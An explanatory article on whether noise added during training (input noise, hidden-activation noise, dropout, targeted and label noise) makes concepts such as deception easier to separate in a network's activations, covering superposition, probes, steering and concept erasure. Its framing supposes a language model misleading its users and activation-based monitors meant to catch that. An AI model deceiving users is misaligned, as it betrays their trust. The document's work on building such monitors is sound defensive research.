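# Can noise added during training make safety-relevant concepts easier to separate inside a neural network?

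## What is representational geometry, and why would anyone want to change it for safety?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, one per neuron. A layer of m neurons therefore maps each input to a point in an m-dimensional activation space. Representational geometry describes how information is arranged in that space, including the lengths of the vectors that represent different properties of the input, the angles between those vectors, and the shape of the cloud of points that many inputs produce.

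The arrangement matters for safety because several methods of supervising language models work on activations instead of output text. A developer who fears that a model is misleading its users can look for a direction in activation space that tracks deception, then raise an alarm when activations move along it, push them the other way, or delete that component. These methods assume that the direction represents only deception, which is doubtful because the same direction may partly represent fiction, sarcasm or bluffing at cards. Engineers have long added noise to networks during training, mostly to help them cope with unfamiliar data. Noise is also a possible remedy for this overlap because it changes which arrangements of directions give the lowest error. It is much less clear whether that change helps with concepts like deception.

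### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a dog appears here". A concept is a feature that people can name, such as deception. Most research in this area assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

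The assumption often holds, but not always. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and hallucination in language models, and others that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Whether a feature appears linear depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear tests distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" discs from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

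Each feature has two directions, which need not be the same. The network writes the feature along the feature direction w. A later layer or an outside observer recovers the feature's value with the readout direction v, by taking the inner product v·h with the activation vector h (the sum of the products of matching entries).

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the small network on which much of the later theory rests. Its input is a list x of n feature values. Each value x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means a sparse feature, one that is rarely active. A matrix W with m rows and n columns squeezes the list into a hidden vector with fewer dimensions than there are features (m < n):

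h = Wx = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … + x_nw_n

Column w_i of the matrix is the feature direction of feature i. The network then tries to rebuild its input:

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Because the output step reuses W, each feature's readout direction in this model is the same as its feature direction. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared difference between input and output small, with more weight on the more important features.

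How the network arranges features depends on their sparsity, or how often they are inactive. When five features were nearly always active and the network had two dimensions, it represented only the two most important features, in directions at right angles. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition. A version of the model without the ReLU never showed superposition.

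Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the readout of another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. Let w_1, w_2 and w_3 have length 1 and stand 120° apart, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2, and set b to zero. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h = w_1 and the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two negative readouts are interference. ReLU sets them to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which recovers the active feature exactly even though three features share two dimensions.

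When features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the output is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h = 0. An empty input also produces h = 0, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

How much error this causes depends on how sparse the features are. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, and each is active independently with probability p. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Shi and colleagues calculate that this readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variation in each feature, about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear estimate explains half the variation whatever p is. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes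 linear superposition, where a linear readout recovers the feature to a set tolerance, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear readout does. A poor linear score can therefore mean that a feature is present but hard to read linearly.

For a general readout direction v_i, and with some random disturbance ξ added to the hidden vector, the reading splits into three parts:

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i)x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j)x_j + v_i·ξ

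These are the signal, the interference from every other active feature, and the noise. The interference term pairs one feature's readout direction with the feature directions of the others.

A single number records how much room a feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity share of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

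where ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i and the sum runs over all features, i included. If w_i is orthogonal (at right angles) to every other direction, only its own term survives in the sum and C_i = 1. An opposed pair gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For the three directions at 120° the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, which gives 2/3. In a regular pentagon the four other directions contribute 1.5 between them, so C_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5. Five shares of 2/5 make 2, the number of dimensions, and the shares in a layer can never add up to more than that number. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. It is purely a measure of geometry: it leaves open how accurately anyone can read the feature or whether the network uses it.

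### Superposition and polysemanticity

Superposition differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition, and this can happen with just two features in two dimensions. If the features' directions lie along the neurons' axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so both capacity shares are still 1 and the features don't interfere.

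Superposition usually produces polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to carry several features. But superposition is a property of the representation space and not of individual neurons, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) puts it. It is visible in the inner products between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

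Whether the neuron axes mean anything depends on the architecture. Some layers apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which singles out the axes and encourages features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Other parts of a network have no privileged basis, including the running vector in a language model to which successive layers add their results. The toy model's hidden vector h has none either, because the ReLU acts on the output rather than on h, and applying the same rotation to every column of W leaves the output unchanged. A training method can therefore make individual neurons easier to label without reducing interference, or the reverse. Only the reduction in interference bears directly on the overlap between concepts.

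### Three meanings of "separable"

Papers on this subject use "separable" to mean at least three things. Feature directions may be orthogonal. A concept may be linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can tell inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Or a concept may be cleanly editable, meaning that someone can change it without changing anything else. This last sense is close to causal separability. In the definition that *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses, two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which non-interfering concepts have orthogonal directions and editing one does not affect the others. Much of the appeal of rearranging a network's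 geometry comes from that ideal, but in practice nearly any combination of these properties can occur without the rest.

A linear readout can recover concepts perfectly even when their directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose w_cat = (1, 0) and w_happy = (0.71, 0.71), which are 45° apart. The readout v_cat = (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and v_happy = (0, 1.41) gives 0 for cat and 1 for happy. This works because each readout direction is orthogonal to the *other* feature's direction. Garg and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with sparse inputs, all the feature directions can be nearly parallel to one another, and each can be nearly at right angles to its own readout, while a linear readout still recovers every feature to within a small error.

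Overlapping directions need longer readouts. For two features of length 1 at an angle θ, the readout that cancels the other feature has length 1/sin θ, which is about 1.4 at 45° and 5.8 at 10°. Noise in h affects the readout's output in proportion to that length, so an overlap that is harmless in a noiseless network may cause large errors in a noisy one. Garg and colleagues also show that if all feature and readout directions must have lengths close to 1, and recovery must be accurate, the features become nearly orthogonal. Exact cancellation also works only because two features fit into two dimensions. With more features than dimensions, some interference has to remain.

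Orthogonal directions do not guarantee that features are readable. The capacity share does not depend on the length of w_i, so a feature with a very short w_i orthogonal to all the others has the maximum share of 1 but can still be too weak to detect over the noise. Orthogonality also does not make two readings independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this using activations spread evenly over a sphere. If the reading along one direction is at its maximum, the reading along any orthogonal direction must be zero, so knowing one reveals something about the other. And if deception and anger tend to occur together in the training examples, a probe for deception may learn to respond to anger, whatever the angle between their directions.

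Editing a readable concept may also have little effect, because the network may not be using it. A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but Lee and colleagues argue that whether later layers use it is a separate question that needs an intervention to test. Shi and colleagues note that even randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, make large families of input properties linearly readable.

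Making two directions orthogonal does not guarantee that one can be edited without affecting the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which two directions were orthogonal by construction, yet removing either one weakened the other in later layers. The layers in between are non-linear and can mix directions that were separate in earlier layers. Measured near-orthogonality is also weak evidence of causal separability, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.016. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to studies that relied on such evidence.

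Features can also be edited cleanly without being orthogonal, at least within one layer. In the cat and happy example, subtracting (v_cat·h)w_cat from the activation removes cat entirely and leaves the happy reading unchanged, despite the 45° angle. But this edit requires knowing both the feature direction and the readout direction accurately, and people working on a real model seldom know both.

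### What detection, steering and erasure do

Safety tools that act on activations mostly take one of three forms, and overlap can hurt each of them in its own way.

A linear probe for detection learns a readout direction v and a threshold from labelled examples, and raises an alarm when v·h passes the threshold. When other features are active, their interference changes v·h. Overlaps that are harmless individually can add up. For example, ten features at full strength, each with an overlap of +0.1 with v, together contribute as much as the concept itself would. The result is a false alarm, or a missed detection if the contributions are negative.

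Steering changes behaviour by adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs. In the model with three directions at 120°, adding w_1 at full strength when only feature 2 is active gives the output (1/2, 1/2, 0). This turns on feature 1 at half strength but also halves feature 2. The right direction can also be hard to find. A common method takes the average activation over examples that show the concept and subtracts the average over examples that do not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction obtained from a limited set of such contrasts may mix in other features that happen to occur alongside the concept, even when the concept itself is linearly present.

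Concept erasure tries to delete a concept from a network's activations. The basic method, set out in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), uses projection to split an activation into a part in the concept's subspace and a part orthogonal to it, then keeps only the orthogonal part. The paper cautions against calling the subspace "causal", which would imply that changing it changes only the concept. The cat and happy example shows why. If someone erases cat by projecting out w_cat, the cat readout for an input that is happy and contains no cat is −0.71 when it should be 0. If they instead project out the direction of v_cat, which is the direction a probe would find, an input with a cat and no happiness gets a happy reading of 0.71. Neither error would occur if the feature directions were orthogonal and the readouts matched them. Something similar happens in full-scale image generators,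 where *SELECT* (2025) finds that the side effects of erasing a concept fall mainly on concepts close to it in meaning, though such concepts don't necessarily overlap in activation space. The cat and happy example doesn't show how much of the unreliability of working safety tools comes from overlap, which has to be measured.

### Kinds of training noise

Training noise is any random disturbance that engineers add while the network learns and normally switch off when people use it. Types of noise differ in where engineers add it and in whether it is stronger in some directions than in others.

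Input noise perturbs the data, for instance the brightness of pixels. In the toy model, it changes the input from x to x + ε and the hidden vector from Wx to Wx + Wε. Because W also transforms the noise, the disturbance in the hidden layer lies along the feature directions and is strongest where many of them are close together.

Hidden-activation noise is added after multiplying by W, giving h = Wx + ξ. The standard choice is isotropic noise, which has equal strength in every direction. Its distribution does not depend on which directions correspond to features or neurons, and rotating the whole representation would not change its effect.

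Dropout sets a random fraction of the neurons to zero at each training step. Unlike isotropic noise, it depends on the axes, because it removes individual neurons rather than arbitrary directions. Dropping a neuron erases a feature that sits on that neuron alone, but removes only part of a feature spread over a hundred neurons. Dropout therefore gives a layer a privileged basis even where the architecture has none.

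Targeted noise is confined to a chosen direction or to chosen inputs. In the directional version, ξ = σzu, where u is a vector of length 1, z is a fresh random number at each step and σ sets the strength. In the input-based version, the noise can cover every direction but is added only when the training text carries a label such as "deceptive". Targeted noise is the only kind on this list that singles out a concept by design. It is also the most demanding to apply, because it requires either reliable labels for the concept or a good estimate of where the network represents it, at a stage of training when that representation may still be changing.

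## What does adding noise do to the objective a network is trained on?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Added noise disturbs the network in a new random way each time it processes an example, so over many steps training lowers the loss averaged over those disturbances. That average can be written as the original loss plus a non-random extra term. From this term, we can tell what the noise penalizes, and therefore whether it pushes the network to change the angles between its feature directions.

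### Noise on the input

Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the loss ½(y(x) − t)². Add noise ξ to the input, independent in each coordinate, with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from the slopes and curvatures of y at x:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σ_i ξ_i ∂y/∂x_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j ξ_iξ_j ∂²y/∂x_i∂x_j

Now substitute this into the loss and average over ξ. Each ξ_i averages to zero, and so does each product of two different coordinates, while ξ_i² averages to σ². To order σ², this leaves

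average loss ≈ ½(y − t)² + (σ²/2) Σ_i (∂y/∂x_i)² + (σ²/2)(y − t) Σ_i ∂²y/∂x_i²

The middle term penalises sensitivity to the input. When there are several outputs, the slopes form a matrix J called the Jacobian, whose entry in row k and column i is ∂y_k/∂x_i. The term is then (σ²/2)‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. For a linear network y = wx, the term equals σ²w²/2 exactly, which is the same as weight decay, a common penalty proportional to the squared weights.

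The last term multiplies the residual y − t by the curvature of the network and can be negative. Suppose y = x², with x = 0 and t = 1. The slope is 0, the curvature is 2 and the residual is −1, so the formula predicts that noise lowers the loss from ½ to ½ − σ². Small noise does lower the loss, because a small movement away from zero in either direction brings x² closer to 1.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the standard reason for dropping this term. (The paper prints it with an extra factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) The function with the lowest squared error returns the average target for each x. Small noise moves the best function away from this average by an amount of order σ². The residual averaged over the targets at each x is therefore also of order σ², though individual residuals can still be large. With the σ²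 in front, the whole term is of order σ⁴, which is negligible. Only the Jacobian penalty remains, which belongs to a family of penalties on derivatives known as Tikhonov regularisers. For small σ, training with that penalty and no noise would give the same weights.

Bishop's argument applies at the optimum, and only if the network is flexible enough to reach the average target. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, the curvature term disappears if either the network is locally linear in the directions of the noise or its predictions are already nearly correct. Because of the second condition, the Jacobian penalty describes the effect of the noise better late in training than early on.

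Some networks never meet that condition. In *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression*, Zou, Huang and Jiang (2026) added noise to images and trained a network to compress them and rebuild the clean originals. Because the network must keep files small, its reconstructions always contain some error, so the curvature term remains at order σ² and matters most when the files are smallest. The Jacobian penalty still had its predicted effect. After training with noise, the encoder reacted about 12% less to small changes in the image, and the full system about 8% less. Zou and colleagues also reduced the noise to zero during training, which prevents the curvature term from doing lasting harm.

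Bishop's reason for dropping the curvature term does not apply to the toy model of superposition either, because the model has too few dimensions to rebuild every input, however long it trains. In ReLU networks, the term is zero almost everywhere because the networks are piecewise linear. All of their curvature is at the boundaries between the linear pieces, where the Taylor expansion fails.

### Noise in every layer

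Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the calculation to networks with Gaussian noise in every layer except the last. For squared error, the main added term is

½ Σ_k σ_k² ‖J_k‖²

Here σ_k² is the variance of the noise in layer k, and J_k is the Jacobian of the final outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Layer 0 is the input, so Bishop's penalty is the k = 0 term of this sum.

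The penalty is strongest near the output. By the chain rule, J_k is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps after layer k, so the step into the output appears in every J_k, while the step from the input to layer 1 appears only in J_0. Consistent with this, Camuto and colleagues found that in six-layer ReLU networks that learned sums of sine waves, the size of the weights fell from each layer to the next with noise but had no such ordering without it.

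They also compared the size of this term with everything the approximation leaves out. The term was larger at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, for 250 random initialisations of a six-layer network, on a set of photographs and a set of house prices. It stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. In separate runs, networks trained with the penalty instead of noise had similar test losses to those trained with noise throughout training. The size comparison covers only the start of training, when wide networks behave almost linearly, whereas Bishop's argument applies to the end.

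Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the network gives the correct answer. With this loss, the penalty weights the sensitivity of each output by the curvature of the loss, which is p(1 − p) for an output with probability p. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Noise therefore penalizes sensitivity most on inputs where the network is unsure, and very little in representations that already give confident predictions.

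### Noise on a hidden vector

The Jacobian penalty limits how strongly outputs react to noise, which is some way from a statement about angles between features. The link is easiest to see in a layer with linear readouts. With h = Wx + ξ as before, the error of readout v_i for feature i is

v_i·h − x_i = (v_i·Wx − x_i) + v_i·ξ

The first part is the error without noise. Squaring the sum gives a cross term, which averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of x. The average of (v_i·ξ)² is left over. To calculate it, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, whose entry in row a and column b is the average of ξ_aξ_b. Then (v_i·ξ)² averages to v_iᵀΣv_i. Put the readouts side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and add up the squared errors of all the features (this time without the factor ½). The added loss is

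Σ_i v_iᵀΣv_i = tr(VᵀΣV)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Shi and colleagues give the formula in this general form. Because the readouts are linear, the result needs no Taylor expansion and holds for noise of any strength. It assumes that Σ is the same for every input, which excludes dropout, whose disturbance grows with the activation it removes.

For isotropic noise, Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The added loss becomes σ² Σ_i ‖v_i‖², which depends only on the lengths of the readouts. Two readouts of length 1 add 2σ² to the loss whether they are 90° or 10° apart. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, derived the same penalty for networks that reconstruct their input through a linear output layer. They concluded that Gaussian noise on the hidden units "simply does weight decay", and it did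 little to improve the features those networks learned.

For noise of variance s² along one direction u of length 1, Σ = s²uuᵀ and the added loss is s² Σ_i (v_i·u)². A readout at right angles to u adds nothing to the loss, and other readouts add more the further they point along u. In the earlier cat and happy example, noise along w_cat doesn't affect the happy readout, which is at right angles to it, but adds s² to the error of the cat readout. This error is unavoidable because the cat readout returns the right value only if v_cat·w_cat = 1. Noise along a concept's own direction therefore always makes that concept harder to read, even when the noise is meant to isolate it.

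The isotropic penalty contains no angles, but the angle between two features can affect it indirectly by changing how long an accurate readout must be. Two features of length 1 at an angle θ need readouts of length 1/sin θ, so the penalty is 2σ²/sin²θ, which is 2σ² at 90°, 4σ² at 45° and about 66σ² at 10°. Isotropic noise therefore favours orthogonal features, but only if something holds the feature lengths at 1. If training can lengthen the features, it can reduce the penalty whatever their angles. For example, doubling the length of every feature and halving every readout leaves the noiseless outputs unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter.

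The toy model cannot avoid the penalty this way, because it uses each feature direction as its own readout. With its ReLU and offsets removed, the penalty is σ² Σ_i ‖w_i‖², and training shortens the features to reduce it. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance c. If σ² is below 2c, the best solutions are the same as without noise, except that every squared length is multiplied by 1 − σ²/(2c), so the angles between features do not change. If the variances differ, the features with the lowest variance shrink most and can vanish. In a model that holds features in superposition, that could leave room for the others to spread out.

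Input noise adds a penalty that depends on the angles between features as well as their lengths. In the same linear model, input noise ε reaches the output as WᵀWε, whose average squared length is σ² Σ_i Σ_j (w_i·w_j)². Poole and colleagues derive a similar sum of squared overlaps for small input noise and conclude that it encourages orthogonal representations. In this model, however, the loss without noise already contains the squared overlaps between different features, and input noise increases the penalty on overlaps and lengths together. When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, input noise again shortens them all by the same factor, multiplying their squared lengths by c/(c + σ²). Neither kind of noise pushes features apart in this linear model.

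When the layers after h are non-linear, J, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to h, replaces Vᵀ, and for small noise the penalty has the form tr(JΣJᵀ). Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, prove a version of this for image classifiers, using noise that is stronger along hidden axes that correlate closely with the label. Their loss combines ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy vector with the squared difference between the clean and noisy outputs. The penalty from the cross-entropy fades as the classifier becomes confident, but the squared difference contributes tr(JΣJᵀ) at full strength regardless of confidence. Their result also includes a residual-times-curvature term, which vanishes wherever the classifier is locally linear.

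### Noise that acts through the gradients

Averaging the loss over the noise leaves out part of how noise affects training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, changes the weights after each small random batch of examples, so each update depends on one draw of the noise rather than the average. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* that noise in the activations makes the errors in these updates lopsided and prone to extreme values. The resulting bias made their networks perform worse. Noise may therefore help training less than the averaged penalty suggests.

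Random updates can also determine which solution a network reaches when several have exactly the same average loss. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning the identity*, using a two-layer linear network whose task is to return its input. The layers are matrices A and B, so the output for input x is BAx. Each layer is the identity plus a trained matrix, so the network already solves the task when all its trained weights are zero. The training targets are y = x + ε, where ε is random error with covariance Σ_ε.

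The covariance in this study describes noise in the labels. The experiment adds no noise to the inputs or hidden activations, so the penalty tr(VᵀΣV) does not apply. The averaged loss is ‖BA − I‖² + tr(Σ_ε), where the label noise contributes only the constant tr(Σ_ε). Every pair of matrices with BA = I therefore minimizes the loss, including pairs in which A badly stretches and skews the input and B reverses the distortion.

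SGD is nevertheless biased towards some of these pairs, because label noise disturbs the weights more at some solutions than at others. In one dimension, with A = a and B = 1/a, the average squared size of the gradient is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is 8 at a = 1 or a = −1 and 17 at a = 2. An SGD run first reaches the set of solutions, then drifts along it until it settles near a = 1 or a = −1. Arditi and colleagues explain the drift with a known approximation, in which SGD with finite steps behaves as if the loss had an extra term equal to a quarter of the learning rate (the size of each step) times the average squared size of a batch's gradient.

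With d dimensions and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the extra term among exact solutions is proportional to

tr(AᵀA) + tr(Σ_ε(AᵀA)⁻¹)

The first part grows when the first layer is large, and the second part grows when the second layer is. Their sum is lowest when AᵀA = Σ_ε^{1/2}, the matrix square root of the noise covariance. If we treat each input coordinate as a feature, the columns of A are the feature directions, and the entries of AᵀA are their inner products.

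Isotropic label noise gives AᵀA = I, so the feature directions are orthogonal and have length 1. Any rotation of them is equally good, so the noise does not align features with individual neurons. In 16 runs with 16 dimensions and two million steps each, the learned layers came close to orthogonal. Adding weight decay removed the freedom to rotate and brought A close to the identity.

Label noise that is stronger in some directions than others gives a different spectrum of singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. The singular values of A are the fourth roots of the noise variances. The first layer therefore stretches a direction twice as much if its label noise variance is 16 times as large, and the second layer shrinks it back. The trained networks followed this law closely. Weight decay pulled the singular values only part of the way towards 1.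 In deeper networks, only the first and last layers depended on the shape of the noise, and each layer in between was a scaled orthogonal matrix.

The formula also implies that label noise would push features together when the errors in different labels are correlated. For two features whose label errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, it puts the feature directions 60° apart. If the errors are independent, Σ_ε and AᵀA are both diagonal, so the directions stay at right angles and differ only in length.

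These results depend on details that real networks may not share. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each trained matrix as a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged, SGD drove the trained weights to zero. They do not prove that SGD reaches the solutions their formula selects, and they report mismatches when the inputs and the label noise have covariances with different principal directions. Their network also has as many dimensions as features, so it does not need superposition. The study shows that gradient noise can select orthogonal directions when there are enough dimensions for them, but not which features a layer with more features than dimensions would separate.

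### Where the approximations fail

The Taylor expansion assumes that slopes and curvatures at one point describe the network over the whole range of the noise. The approximation can therefore fail when the noise is large, as it does in the earlier example, y = x² at x = 0 with target 1. For Gaussian noise, the exact average loss is ½ − σ² + 1.5σ⁴, and the approximation is ½ − σ². At σ = 0.1 the two differ by only 0.00015. At σ = 1 the exact loss is 1, but the approximation gives −½, and a squared error cannot be negative.

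The effect of strong noise can also differ from what the formula predicts. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes an image model that detects defects such as blur and air bubbles in pictures of tissue. Adding noise to an auxiliary input during training raised the gap between the scores of clean and defective patches from 1.34 standard deviations to between 1.71 and 1.82. The Jacobian penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise, so varying the noise strength eightfold should have changed the penalty 64-fold. Yet across that range, the gap changed by less than it typically varies between training runs with different random seeds. This is only one small task, but the result is a reason not to use the formula to choose a noise level.

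ReLUs cause a further problem, as the earlier example of three feature directions at 120° shows. When one feature is active at full strength, the readouts of the other two are −½. The ReLU is flat there, so its slope is zero and those readouts add nothing to the Jacobian penalty. But isotropic noise with a standard deviation of ½ pushes each of them above zero about 16% of the time, and the output then shows a feature that is absent. How often this happens depends on how far below zero interference has moved the readout, and therefore on the angle between the features. Isotropic noise can thus affect angles even in a model that reuses its feature directions as readouts, and neither the Jacobian penalty nor tr(VᵀΣV) includes this effect.

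## Does noise spread a concept over many neurons or concentrate it in a few?

The effect depends on the type of noise. Dropout penalises a network for relying heavily on any single neuron, which tends to spread features out. Gaussian noise on the input of a ReLU layer tends to make fewer neurons fire on each input. Isotropic noise on a hidden vector that has no privileged basis does neither, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

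A concept can spread over more neurons without changing the angles between feature directions, as the earlier example of a 45° rotation showed. The spread matters most to people who work with individual neurons, for example by labelling one "deception" or switching it off. If a concept is split equally between two neurons, switching off one leaves half of the concept, whereas projecting out its feature direction, (0.71, 0.71), removes all of it.

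### Dropout as a penalty on important neurons

Suppose a network stores a feature on one neuron, and dropout sets each neuron to zero with probability D. The feature vanishes on a fraction D of training steps. If the network keeps copies on several neurons, the feature vanishes only when dropout removes all the copies at once. With D = 0.2, the feature vanishes on 20% of steps with one copy, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

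In linear networks, we can calculate exactly how this changes the loss. Let neuron k have incoming weights a_k and outgoing weights c_k, so that it adds (a_k·x)c_k to the output. Dropout multiplies this contribution by 0 with probability D and by 1/(1 − D) otherwise. The rescaling keeps the average contribution unchanged, but the multiplier has a variance of D/(1 − D). For inputs that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, show that the squared error averaged over dropout is

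average loss = loss without dropout + D/(1 − D) · Σ_k ‖a_k‖²‖c_k‖²

In a network that passes on a single feature at full strength, the sum is 1 if one neuron carries the feature with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. If m neurons carry it equally, each has incoming and outgoing weights of 1/√m, each term is 1/m², and the sum is 1/m. At D = 0.2, sharing the feature among ten neurons therefore cuts the penalty from 0.25 to 0.025. Dropout disturbs the shared feature more often, because all ten neurons stay on in only 11% of steps. But each disturbance is much smaller, and squared error penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones.

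Mianjy and colleagues prove that at every optimum the product ‖a_k‖‖c_k‖ is the same for all neurons, a condition they call equalised. When the outgoing weights are tied to the incoming ones, every local minimum is also equalised, however low the dropout rate. They checked this on linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden neurons. The products became equal during training, and more dropout made this happen faster.

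Earlier analyses could not show whether noise spreads a concept over many neurons or concentrates it in a few. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) studied dropout as a regulariser in generalised linear models, which have no hidden layer. Cavazza and colleagues (2018) studied the same penalty for splitting a fixed matrix into two factors. As Mianjy and colleagues point out, they described only the product of the factors, which does not determine how much each neuron contributes.

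Neurons can carry equal loads without each concept being spread out. Take two features with orthogonal directions and tied weights. If both have squared length 1, storing one on each neuron gives a sum of squared loads of 1² + 1² = 2. Rotating both by 45°, so that each neuron responds to both, also gives 2, so dropout favours neither arrangement. If the squared lengths are instead 1.5 and 0.5, storing one feature per neuron gives 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. The same rotation puts half of each feature's squared length on each neuron, which lowers the sum to 2. So in a linear network, dropout can favour polysemantic neurons when some features are stronger than others. The two directions stay orthogonal after the rotation, so interference does not change.

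These results may not carry over to ordinary networks. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends them to deep linear networks but leaves non-linear activation functions as an open question. For deep ReLU networks, *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty can be negative, depends on the labels as well as the inputs, and often doesn't increase steadily with the dropout rate. Raising the dropout rate therefore does not necessarily spread a concept over more neurons.

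### When dropout stops neurons from specialising

*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) gives an exact theory for one kind of non-linear network, a two-layer "student" that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind. The student trains on a new random example at each step. Its neurons use an S-shaped activation function, and its output is the unweighted sum of their activations. If we treat each teacher neuron as a feature, the theory describes how the student divides features among its own neurons.

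With two student neurons and one teacher neuron, both students learn the same feature, and each also picks up a random component from noise in the data. Without dropout, the students train on the same examples, so their random components are similar and add up in the output. Dropout makes each student train alone some of the time, so the random components become less alike and partly cancel. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), a follow-up to this work, gives the same explanation. When each student was active 68% of the time, the test error was much lower than without dropout, even though each student was less well aligned with the teacher. Neurons can therefore share a feature while becoming less correlated in everything else.

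The result for several features is less encouraging. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, training first reaches a plateau on which every student neuron is equally aligned with every teacher neuron. Without dropout, the plateau is unstable, and each student neuron eventually aligns most with one teacher neuron. Mori and Mignacco show that, for small learning rates, the plateau becomes stable once the dropout rate passes a critical value. The student's neurons then never specialise and all remain polysemantic.

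This does more harm than a rotation. On the plateau, in the limit of small learning rates, all the student neurons have the same weights, so the hidden layer carries only one number and no readout can recover several features from it. A student that never specialises can still have a lower error than one that does when the labels are very noisy, as happened in some of Mori and Mignacco's runs with two student neurons and one teacher. Their student had fixed output weights, and they note that more complex patterns of specialisation can appear when training adjusts those weights too.

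### Redundancy across many layers

Spreading a feature also protects it as it passes through a deep network. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat each layer as a noisy communication channel. Let C be the most information a layer can transmit without dropout. If the network stores information with no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction D of whatever is left, and after N layers the capacity is about

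C(1 − D)^N

If the network adds redundancy and uses it to repair the damage at each layer, it can keep about

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For D = 0.2 and N = 10, the network without error correction keeps 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 of C, and the network with error correction keeps 0.8.

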